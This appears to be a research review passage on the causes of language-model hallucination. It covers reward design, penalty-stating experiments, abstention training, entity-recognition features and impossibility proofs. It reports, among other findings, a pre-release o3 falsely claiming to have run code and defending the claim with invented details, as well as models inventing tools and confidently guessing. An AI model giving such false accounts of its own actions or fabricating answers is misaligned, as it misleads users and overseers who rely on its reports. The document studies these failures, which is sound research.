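Yu and colleagues set a strict standard for showing that improving a model's reasoning makes it less factually reliable. A study must compare two versions of the same starting model that differ in one specified respect, and it must measure both reasoning and factual reliability under the same conditions. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard. They stress that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

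Their main objection to the comparison by Yao and colleagues is that data, rewards and training algorithms all vary together. The same objection applies to Li and Ng's pairs and to the main comparison by Yoon and colleagues. Experiments within one model are cleaner:

| Comparison | What differs | What it can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Li and Ng: model pairs | Usually data, reward, algorithm and written reasoning | No single cause |
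| Yoon and colleagues: model pairs | Data, reward, algorithm and written reasoning | No single cause |
| Yoon and colleagues: edited reasoning | The text of the reasoning | The effect of that text on one model |
| Mei and colleagues, Lacombe and colleagues | The reasoning budget | The effect of allowing more reasoning |

The experiments in the last two rows keep the trained model fixed, so they can't measure the effect of training with a binary reward. Even the effect of changing the reasoning budget can be hard to interpret on factual questions, because the change can alter which questions a model answers. Yu and colleagues cite this as one reason error rates don't rise or fall steadily with longer reasoning.

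Several studies support the idea that right-or-wrong rewards favour answering, but none tests it decisively. One proposed test is to train copies of one base model with different rewards, keeping the data, computing budget and algorithm the same, and to repeat each run several times. Researchers would then count false answers, useful answers and needless abstentions on the same questions. The experiments in *TruthRL* came close to this design but did not use reasoning models.

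Two of the models that Yoon and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison of a model before and after RLVR. Skywork made OR1-Preview by training the distilled Qwen model further with RLVR, so the differences between them are mostly due to that training. The ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA, while the AUROC improved by about 0.01 on each. With 1,000 questions per test, changes this small could be due to chance. The results give little sign that RLVR made the model much more overconfident, but DeepSeek-R1's own reinforcement learning may already have affected the distilled model through distillation.

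## Experiments that tell the model what a wrong answer costs

A model might guess because it calculates that guessing can raise its score but not lower it, or from habit, because training has made answering its usual response to a question. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by stating in the prompt that wrong answers lose points, and varying how many. A model that calculates should abstain more as the penalty rises, while one that guesses from habit should abstain about as often as before.

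Overconfidence makes the results harder to interpret. With a 9-point penalty for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, but a model that is wrongly 99% confident in every answer should still answer every question. If abstention doesn't rise with the penalty, that is evidence of a guessing habit only if the model has some sign of its own uncertainty.

### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

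In a *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first without a scoring rule and then with one. For the scoring rule, they set a threshold, told the model to abstain if its chance of being correct was lower, and offered partial credit for abstaining. The thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At 0%, they told the model never to abstain.

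The main purpose was to find out whether stating the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise it said "I don't know". When wrong answers carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. The table shows average scores without and with the check.

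| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

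The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. The first two columns score the same replies, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every score.

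Part of this reversal comes from the design. In the third column the check never leads to abstention, so Gemini's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 comes from choosing between two answers. Once errors lose a point, the check helps whether or not the prompt states the rule. Stating the rule lets the same system do well at every penalty, because it has the information to decide when to abstain.

The models responded to the rule, but much too weakly. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

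A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, changed far more. It left 63.2% of the questions unanswered with no rule and only 1.5% when told never to abstain. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5-mini therefore doesn't guess from a fixed habit, but it could have followed this instruction without weighing any payoffs.

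### Heavier penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, raised the penalty for wrong answers much further. They gave three tests to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using penalties of 0, 1, 5, 25 and 100. In the prompt, they offered 0 points for "I don't know" and asked the model to maximize its expected reward.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 25, a model that answers every question and gets 6% wrong scores an average of −0.56. The models also almost never abstained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

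On the harder science questions in GPQA, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100 increased GPT-4o's abstention rate from 4.9% to 20.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 1.6% to 10.9%. But with a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident, and no model got more than about 74% of these questions right, so both models were still answering far too often.

In some cases a model considered the penalty in its written reasoning and answered anyway. On a GSM8K problem about two people's salaries, with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted an ambiguity and wrote out "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then continued "But if forced to choose..." and answered 99,076.92, which counted as wrong. (That is the correct total if both salaries rose by 40%, so the answer key may be at fault.)

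Overconfidence could explain such results if the models were nearly certain of their answers. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues tested this by having ten models state their confidence under penalties from 0.1 to 100. Neither abstention nor stated confidence changed much with the penalty. On 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the models' decisions to answer or abstain matched what their stated confidence called for in only 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, had the lowest rate.

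The models therefore often answered even when their stated confidence implied a negative expected score for answering. When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the threshold to the stated confidence, all ten scores improved but remained below zero because the stated confidence was too high. The models thus had two separate faults, overconfidence and a failure to abstain when their stated confidence was below the threshold.

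The wording of the prompts may have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain. RiskEval's prompt described the model as a "careful expert test-taker" and requested its "best answer", and the prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* requested "an answer that maximizes the expected reward". In RiskEval, however, also telling the model to use its confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

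Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that the reward for abstaining had more influence than the penalty for errors. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA and made it guess after every abstention to measure the share of potential errors it had withheld. With 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for an abstention, it withheld 48%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed this share, to 47%, although the confidence needed to justify an answer rose from 70% to more than 99%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased the share to 78%. An abstention then earned 40 times as many points as a correct answer, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the answers it would have got right.

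*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a clearer response in four models without extended reasoning. The researchers told the models to answer a four-option question only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered every question because a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Because of this selection, Gemma's results show only that it can respond to a threshold.

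The same researchers showed that changing a model's confidence can change how often it abstains. They shifted Gemma's internal activations along a direction associated with confidence, and its abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence end to 7.0% at the high-confidence end. So at least one model that ignored a stated threshold under ordinary wording had a usable internal signal of doubt.

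### Naming the reply or raising the threshold

A prompt that states a penalty usually also tells the model that it may abstain, so a rise in abstention could come from either part. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the two separately. The main results cover 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from successive stages of their training. Moon used the scoring rule from *Nature* on 500 factual questions, with and without an extra line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

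| | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

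A rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but abstention rose little or not at all in other models that started lower. As the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention went from 38% to 41% in Phi-4 and from 63% to 66% in Qwen3-14B, and stayed at 50% in Mistral 7B.

Other wording changes also mattered more than the threshold. Different phrasings of the 75% rule produced abstention rates from 10% to 35%, while an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, with no threshold, produced 55%. Zong and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they asked models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. GPT-5 mini then answered 29% of questions instead of 97%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% instead of 96%. But offering the reply doesn't always work. On MedQA, "I don't know" was one of the listed options, and no model chose it.

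Moon also checked decisions on individual questions. A model that compares a fixed level of confidence with a threshold should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in the worst case.

Next, Moon removed the need for the models to judge their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described a quiz question without showing a real question or answer. Qwen3-14B did much better than average when shown its own answers, scoring 0.46, but this ability barely affected its abstention on real questions.

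Moon is an independent researcher working alone, and the models are small and mostly not reasoning models. The four frontier models in *Nature* responded more to the same wording, and in three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model applied the stated probability better. Moon's results are strong evidence that a model can abstain often without following the threshold, but weaker evidence about how the best current models behave.

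### Training models to follow a stated penalty

If models don't follow a stated penalty by default, reinforcement learning might teach them to. Mohamadi and colleagues first trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty, using ternary rewards on difficult competition mathematics.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
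| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Abstention differed by 34 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties. The researchers then trained one model on all five penalties, with the penalty chosen at random and stated in the prompt, and its abstention varied by only 8 points. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better, so the changing penalty seems to have acted partly as noise in training. According to Moon, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* had a similar result, in which the model's decisions didn't respond to the threshold in the prompt.

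Moon tried supervised fine-tuning instead, with OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The training examples, which included thresholds of 50% and 90%, showed the model answering when its estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold and otherwise replying "I don't know". After training, the model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient threshold of 30%, which wasn't in the training examples. It answered 4% at 60% and 1% at 75%, which weren't in the examples either.

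Training on four thresholds, in a single run, worked better. The model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and at each new threshold, the share it answered fell between the shares at the neighbouring thresholds. It still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its choice of questions to answer didn't follow the training rule more closely at the new threshold than at a neighbouring one.

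The learned caution also largely disappeared after a small change to the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 75% to answering more than 93%. The model trained on four also went back to answering 93%. Both models seem to have learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt more than to the penalty for an error.

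Training on two thresholds worked better with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the unseen threshold of 75%, where always abstaining scores 0, its average score rose from −0.05 to 0.09 after training. One possible reason is that 29% of its training questions at the 90% threshold called for an answer, compared with 3% for OLMo 3, so its training included more cases in which answering was right under a strict rule. Moon did a single run and tested it on 500 questions.

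### Calculation, habit and everyday use

If a model guessed because it had calculated that guessing would raise its score, it would have abstained on at least some medical questions when an error carried a 100-point penalty. The results therefore count against deliberate score-seeking as the usual reason for guessing. The stakes may still have some influence, since most of the frontier models tested in *Nature* abstained more as the threshold rose, with the rest of the wording unchanged. Students who know about a penalty tend to err in the opposite direction and leave too many questions blank.

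This doesn't refute the claim that right-or-wrong rewards teach models to guess, because the claim doesn't depend on models calculating whether to guess. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common whether or not the model has information about the reward. A model trained on many thousands of questions where answers sometimes earned a point and abstentions never did could answer by default, and a sentence about penalties might not change that.

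Mohamadi and colleagues reach this conclusion about their 11 models. But they didn't vary how those models were trained, so their prompting experiment can't show where the habit came from. Fine-tuning on examples that nearly all contain an answer could also produce it. The experiments that trained separate models with different rewards are better evidence that rewards can create or remove the habit.

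Some models may also be unable to apply the rule, which would look the same as habit in a test that records only abstention. Moon's small models mostly failed even when they were given the probability. Moon also cites a 2025 experiment by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which frontier models made better decisions when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Those models had more of the necessary skill than they used when doing everything in one reply.

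Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a model's behavior when nobody mentions scoring matters more to most of them. Models can differ greatly in this behavior, as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini do on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure whether a model can judge from context how serious an error would be. A company could put a threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions, but Moon's results suggest that, at least for small models, the wording of the instruction would matter more than the number.

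## Causes of hallucination other than grading

Changing how tests and rewards treat abstention would not remove every hallucination. Pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge where a fact appears only once in the data, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can inflate stated confidence, and one faulty step can lead a long chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. Researchers have also studied tool use, how models recognize names, raters' preferences, and the limits of computation as possible causes. Some of these explanations compete with the grading explanation, while others complement it.

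### Invented actions and missing tools

o3's extra errors on PersonQA may all come from answering more often, but its false accounts of its own actions need another explanation. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the claim, the model defended it with more invented details.

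Transluce suggested several possible causes. One was the guessing incentive, since rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to say when it can't do a task. Another was specific to OpenAI's design, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn. If a user then asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model no longer had that information and could only make up an explanation.

Credit for abstaining would do little about the missing information, and a check of the final answer alone wouldn't detect the invented account.

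Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, studied a similar fault in open models. They collected requests that each needed one particular tool, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village, and then withheld that tool. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The honest reply in both cases is that the needed tool is missing. A language-model judge recorded a hallucination if the model invented a tool or tried to use the wrong one. The table shows the hallucination rates over 296 requests per condition.

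| Model | Change | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on tool use, without written reasoning | 34.8% → 41.4% | 54.7% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same training, with written reasoning | 34.8% → 90.2% | 54.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruct version → version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct version → version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
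| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

The top two rows are the most informative, because the two models had the same data, reward and algorithm and differed only in the required reasoning step. The reward alone therefore can't explain why one model invented tools in 41% of cases and the other in 90%. Hallucination also rose when the researchers trained the model on GSM8K school mathematics problems, which involve no tools.

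Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase has more to do with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned also improved more on its training task, from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model reached only 0.28, so training may simply have changed it more. The Qwen3 rows avoid this problem because both modes use the same trained model. The effect there is mostly small, with a large jump only for the 8B model given an irrelevant tool. With no tools available, switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the number of invented tools from about 12 to 16.

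The researchers also checked whether the trained model had just become worse at following instructions. Its scores on two tests of that skill fell by only 1 to 3 points, and its score on a test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Telling the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the 90.2% rate only to 87.5%. Preference training on pairs of honest and fabricated replies lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on the training task dropped from 0.45 to 0.34.

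Ravikumar attributes these results to grading. Training on GSM8K rewards only a matching number, so on this view the model learns to always answer, even when it should decline. The experiment can't rule this out, because no version of the reward rewarded declining. Both explanations could be right, since written reasoning could strengthen a habit that the reward never discourages. Adding a reward for declining, with and without written reasoning, would help separate the two.

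### When a familiar name passes for knowledge

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of whether it can answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and found features that indicate whether the model recognizes an athlete or a film. The features came from a model without chat training, yet manipulating them changed how often the chat version refused to answer. Chat training seems to have used a mechanism that already existed.

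In 2025, researchers traced more of this mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and "known answer" features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognizes the name and answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the "can't answer" features stay active and the model says it has no record of him. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

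This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes the name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. But the circuit seems to explain only part of the behavior, since many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' natural activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

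*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) later found a similar effect in Gemma-4-12B by shifting the model's activations along a direction associated with familiarity. At one extreme, the model refused every question about well-known people, and at the other it refused none about obscure or invented people. Shifting the activations along a separate direction reduced refusals without affecting familiarity, so recognizing a name and deciding whether to answer are at least partly distinct steps.

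A model can have a good internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still not act on it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a family of Polish language models that wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes, although a simple probe of their activations could detect unfamiliar names almost perfectly. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five samples for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones, and 7 of 42 well-known ones.

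Better grading might fix the Polish models' failure, because the signal exists and training could connect it to abstaining. Grading explains the Karpathy error less well, because the signal itself was wrong and a model that followed it perfectly would still have answered.

### Raters who prefer confident replies

Preference training also creates an incentive to hallucinate. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, raters often favor confident, fluent replies. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) write that raters also prefer replies that agree with them, and cite a 2024 study that found a tendency to please users in five deployed assistants.

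Such preferences could encourage false answers where a right-or-wrong reward has no effect. When every attempt at a stranger's birthday scores 0, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, but a reward model trained on human preferences can still rank the attempts. If it scores a specific false date higher than "I don't know", training favors the false date.

Some of the best evidence that overconfidence can arise separately from RLVR comes from older models. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) compared Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version on questions that each model could answer correctly when asked plainly, adding distracting introductions to induce errors. In about 20% of the original model's errors, the first token of the answer had a probability of at least 0.5. In about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors, that probability was at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues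 point out that OpenAI had already reported poorer calibration after such training for GPT-4 in 2023, well before it released its first reasoning model.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern on 22,267 questions. The models made their errors with low confidence before post-training, which moved thousands of errors above 95% confidence. In 68.4% of the confident errors, the model repeated the same invented name when the researchers sampled it again. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for separating right from wrong answers in the original models but only 0.51 in the instruction-tuned ones. The effect largely persisted when the researchers removed the chat formatting, so the cause lies mainly in the trained models, not the prompt format.

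These comparisons cover post-training as a whole, and neither experiment varied only the raters' preference for confident prose. Fine-tuning on examples that nearly always contain an answer could have a similar effect. Tulu 3, by contrast, abstained more often on unanswerable questions after preference training, and Yin and colleagues used preference training to reduce how often models invented tools. Preference training can evidently teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on which replies the raters or judges prefer.

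### Proofs that errors are unavoidable

Some theorists argue that no change to training could eliminate hallucination. In a 2024 proof summarized by Müller and colleagues, Ziwei Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They show that no language model can avoid such mismatches on all inputs.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* gives a version of the argument that numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the truth so that the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The paper also claims that every model must be wrong infinitely often, but its proof contains an error. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which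 is always k, so the proof still guarantees only one wrong answer per model. Assigning questions to models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix this, because every model would come up infinitely often.

The argument defines the correct answers specifically so that the models get them wrong. Real birthdays aren't chosen that way, so the argument doesn't show how often a model must be wrong about them.

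The proof counts an abstention as a hallucination. If model 5 replies "I don't know" to question 5, the construction makes some other reply correct. But an abstention doesn't present a falsehood as fact, which is why the simple database system that Kalai and colleagues describe can avoid hallucination altogether.

A system can also avoid wrong answers on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. It could run each program for a million steps, then answer "yes" if the program has stopped and "I don't know" if it hasn't. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem for every program, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* infers that a model must give infinitely many wrong answers. That follows only if the model always has to answer "yes" or "no".

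Ravikumar also describes a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that give consistent answers to differently worded versions of a problem. If such a system always answers, it must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including one in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this only by computing, in effect, when to say "I don't know". Ravikumar doesn't claim that current language models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply to them directly.

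These results show why a reliable model needs to abstain, but they don't explain why real models so often fail to do so. They also can't explain why gpt-5-thinking-mini gives far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, because the limit they describe applies to all models.

### Separating guesses from confident mistakes

Researchers can estimate how much hallucination better abstention could prevent by sorting errors according to the model's own confidence signals. Abstaining when confidence is low would prevent the low-confidence errors, but not the errors for which those signals are as strong as they are for correct answers.

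Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by whether the model was drawing on something it had learned about the subject. A model might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together. For an obscure person, it might produce a plausible city unconnected with the name. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as "associated" if the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer.

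Llama-3-8B got 8,787 of 12,293 questions wrong, and 1,406 of those errors (16%) were associated. The share depended heavily on how well known the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views:

| Subject | Correct | Associated error | Other error | Associated, of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Most popular third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

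The cutoff is strict, since many correct answers would also fall below the average for correct answers. Even so, methods that use a model's internal states or confidence detected the other errors much better than the associated ones, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93 compared with 0.48 to 0.69. After the researchers trained the model to refuse, it declined to answer 82% of the questions behind the other errors and 33% of those behind the associated ones.

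Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, defined a confident mistake differently, as a wrong answer with more confidence than the average correct one. They measured confidence in several ways, including P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true when asked to judge it. These are the shares of errors on TriviaQA that counted as confident mistakes:

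| Model | Token probability | Agreement among samples | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 32% | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23% | 42% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 20% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 53% | 78% | 39% |

Confident mistakes make up from about a fifth to more than three quarters of the smaller Qwen model's errors, depending on how confidence is measured. They make up a larger share of errors in the bigger models when confidence is measured by agreement among samples, but a smaller share when it is measured by the confidence the models state. However the researchers asked the models to decline questions they couldn't answer, the models declined less often on questions where they had made confident mistakes than on those where they had made other errors.

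Stated confidence is a particularly poor way to identify guesses, because models often state high confidence for everything. *INFACT* (2026) examined 888 wrong answers from eight models that answer questions about videos. The models stated at least 70% confidence in 797 of these answers, and stated 40% or less or expressed uncertainty in only 39. The paper warns that a guess can also come with high confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), frontier models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence in answers that were right far less often. None abstained, though the test gave no credit for abstaining.

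### Errors on facts the model knows

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the knowledge to give the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore classify errors by the model's knowledge as well as its confidence. They test whether a model reliably answers a question when asked directly, then look for errors when the wording or context changes. As a check, they edited the models' internal activations to encourage correct answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the model had reliably answered when asked directly, and by less than 8% on questions it hadn't.

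In the earlier experiments in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10% to 40% of errors on known facts passed the researchers' threshold for high certainty. The researchers had deliberately induced these errors, and one of the two introductions they used told the model that guessing is better than not answering because trying can earn partial points. The experiments therefore show that confident errors on known facts exist, but the percentages are a poor estimate of how common such errors are in ordinary use.

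Long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to make such errors. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) had a second model find the hallucinated step in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. If the step contained a false fact, the researchers asked the original model about that fact on its own, and it answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated samples. Missing knowledge caused very few of the hallucinations in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model.

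*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. It tested them with questions about pairs of items, along with two separate questions covering the knowledge each pair required. When both separate answers were right, DeepSeek V3.2 still got the paired question wrong 34% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 19%, GPT-5.2 8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. These cases made up more than half of each model's errors on the paired questions. Whether a better abstention rule would catch them depends on the model's confidence in its final answer, and DeepSeek's average stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

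### Why no single percentage follows

By a rough calculation from Cheang and colleagues' results, refusal training would remove about 74% of Llama-3-8B's errors if it removed 82% of ordinary errors and 33% of associated ones across the whole set. It would remove about 81% of errors on the least popular subjects and about 68% on the most popular. A developer would also need to know how many correct answers the model lost, since a model that refuses everything makes no errors.

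The choice of questions also affects other ways of sorting errors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the wording of prompts and found that most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same, as expected for common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a medical test, far more of the errors were random, which suggests guessing.

Even a perfect count of preventable errors would not measure the share caused by grading. Llama 3.1 8B, in the *TruthRL* experiments without documents, shows the difference. Compared with the starting model, binary training added about 10 points of errors, or 16% of the final total. Compared with the ternary reward, it left about 43 more points of errors, or 68%. The first figure measures what the binary reward added, and the second includes errors that a different reward could have removed but that were there from the start. (Meta's use of accuracy benchmarks may have contributed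 to the starting model's errors, which neither figure can show.)

Grading may also contribute to some confident mistakes. Training on right-or-wrong rewards could make a model surer of a wrong answer, so that the error no longer looks like a guess. Conversely, a model may guess despite a weak signal because its fine-tuning examples always contained an answer.

When causes combine, there may be no unique way to divide the errors among them. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training without written reasoning raised the rate of invented tools by about 7 points, and the same training with written reasoning raised it by about 55. If a reward for declining had prevented most of the 55-point increase, then removing the reasoning and fixing the reward would each have prevented many of the same errors, so the shares attributed to the two causes could add up to more than 100%.
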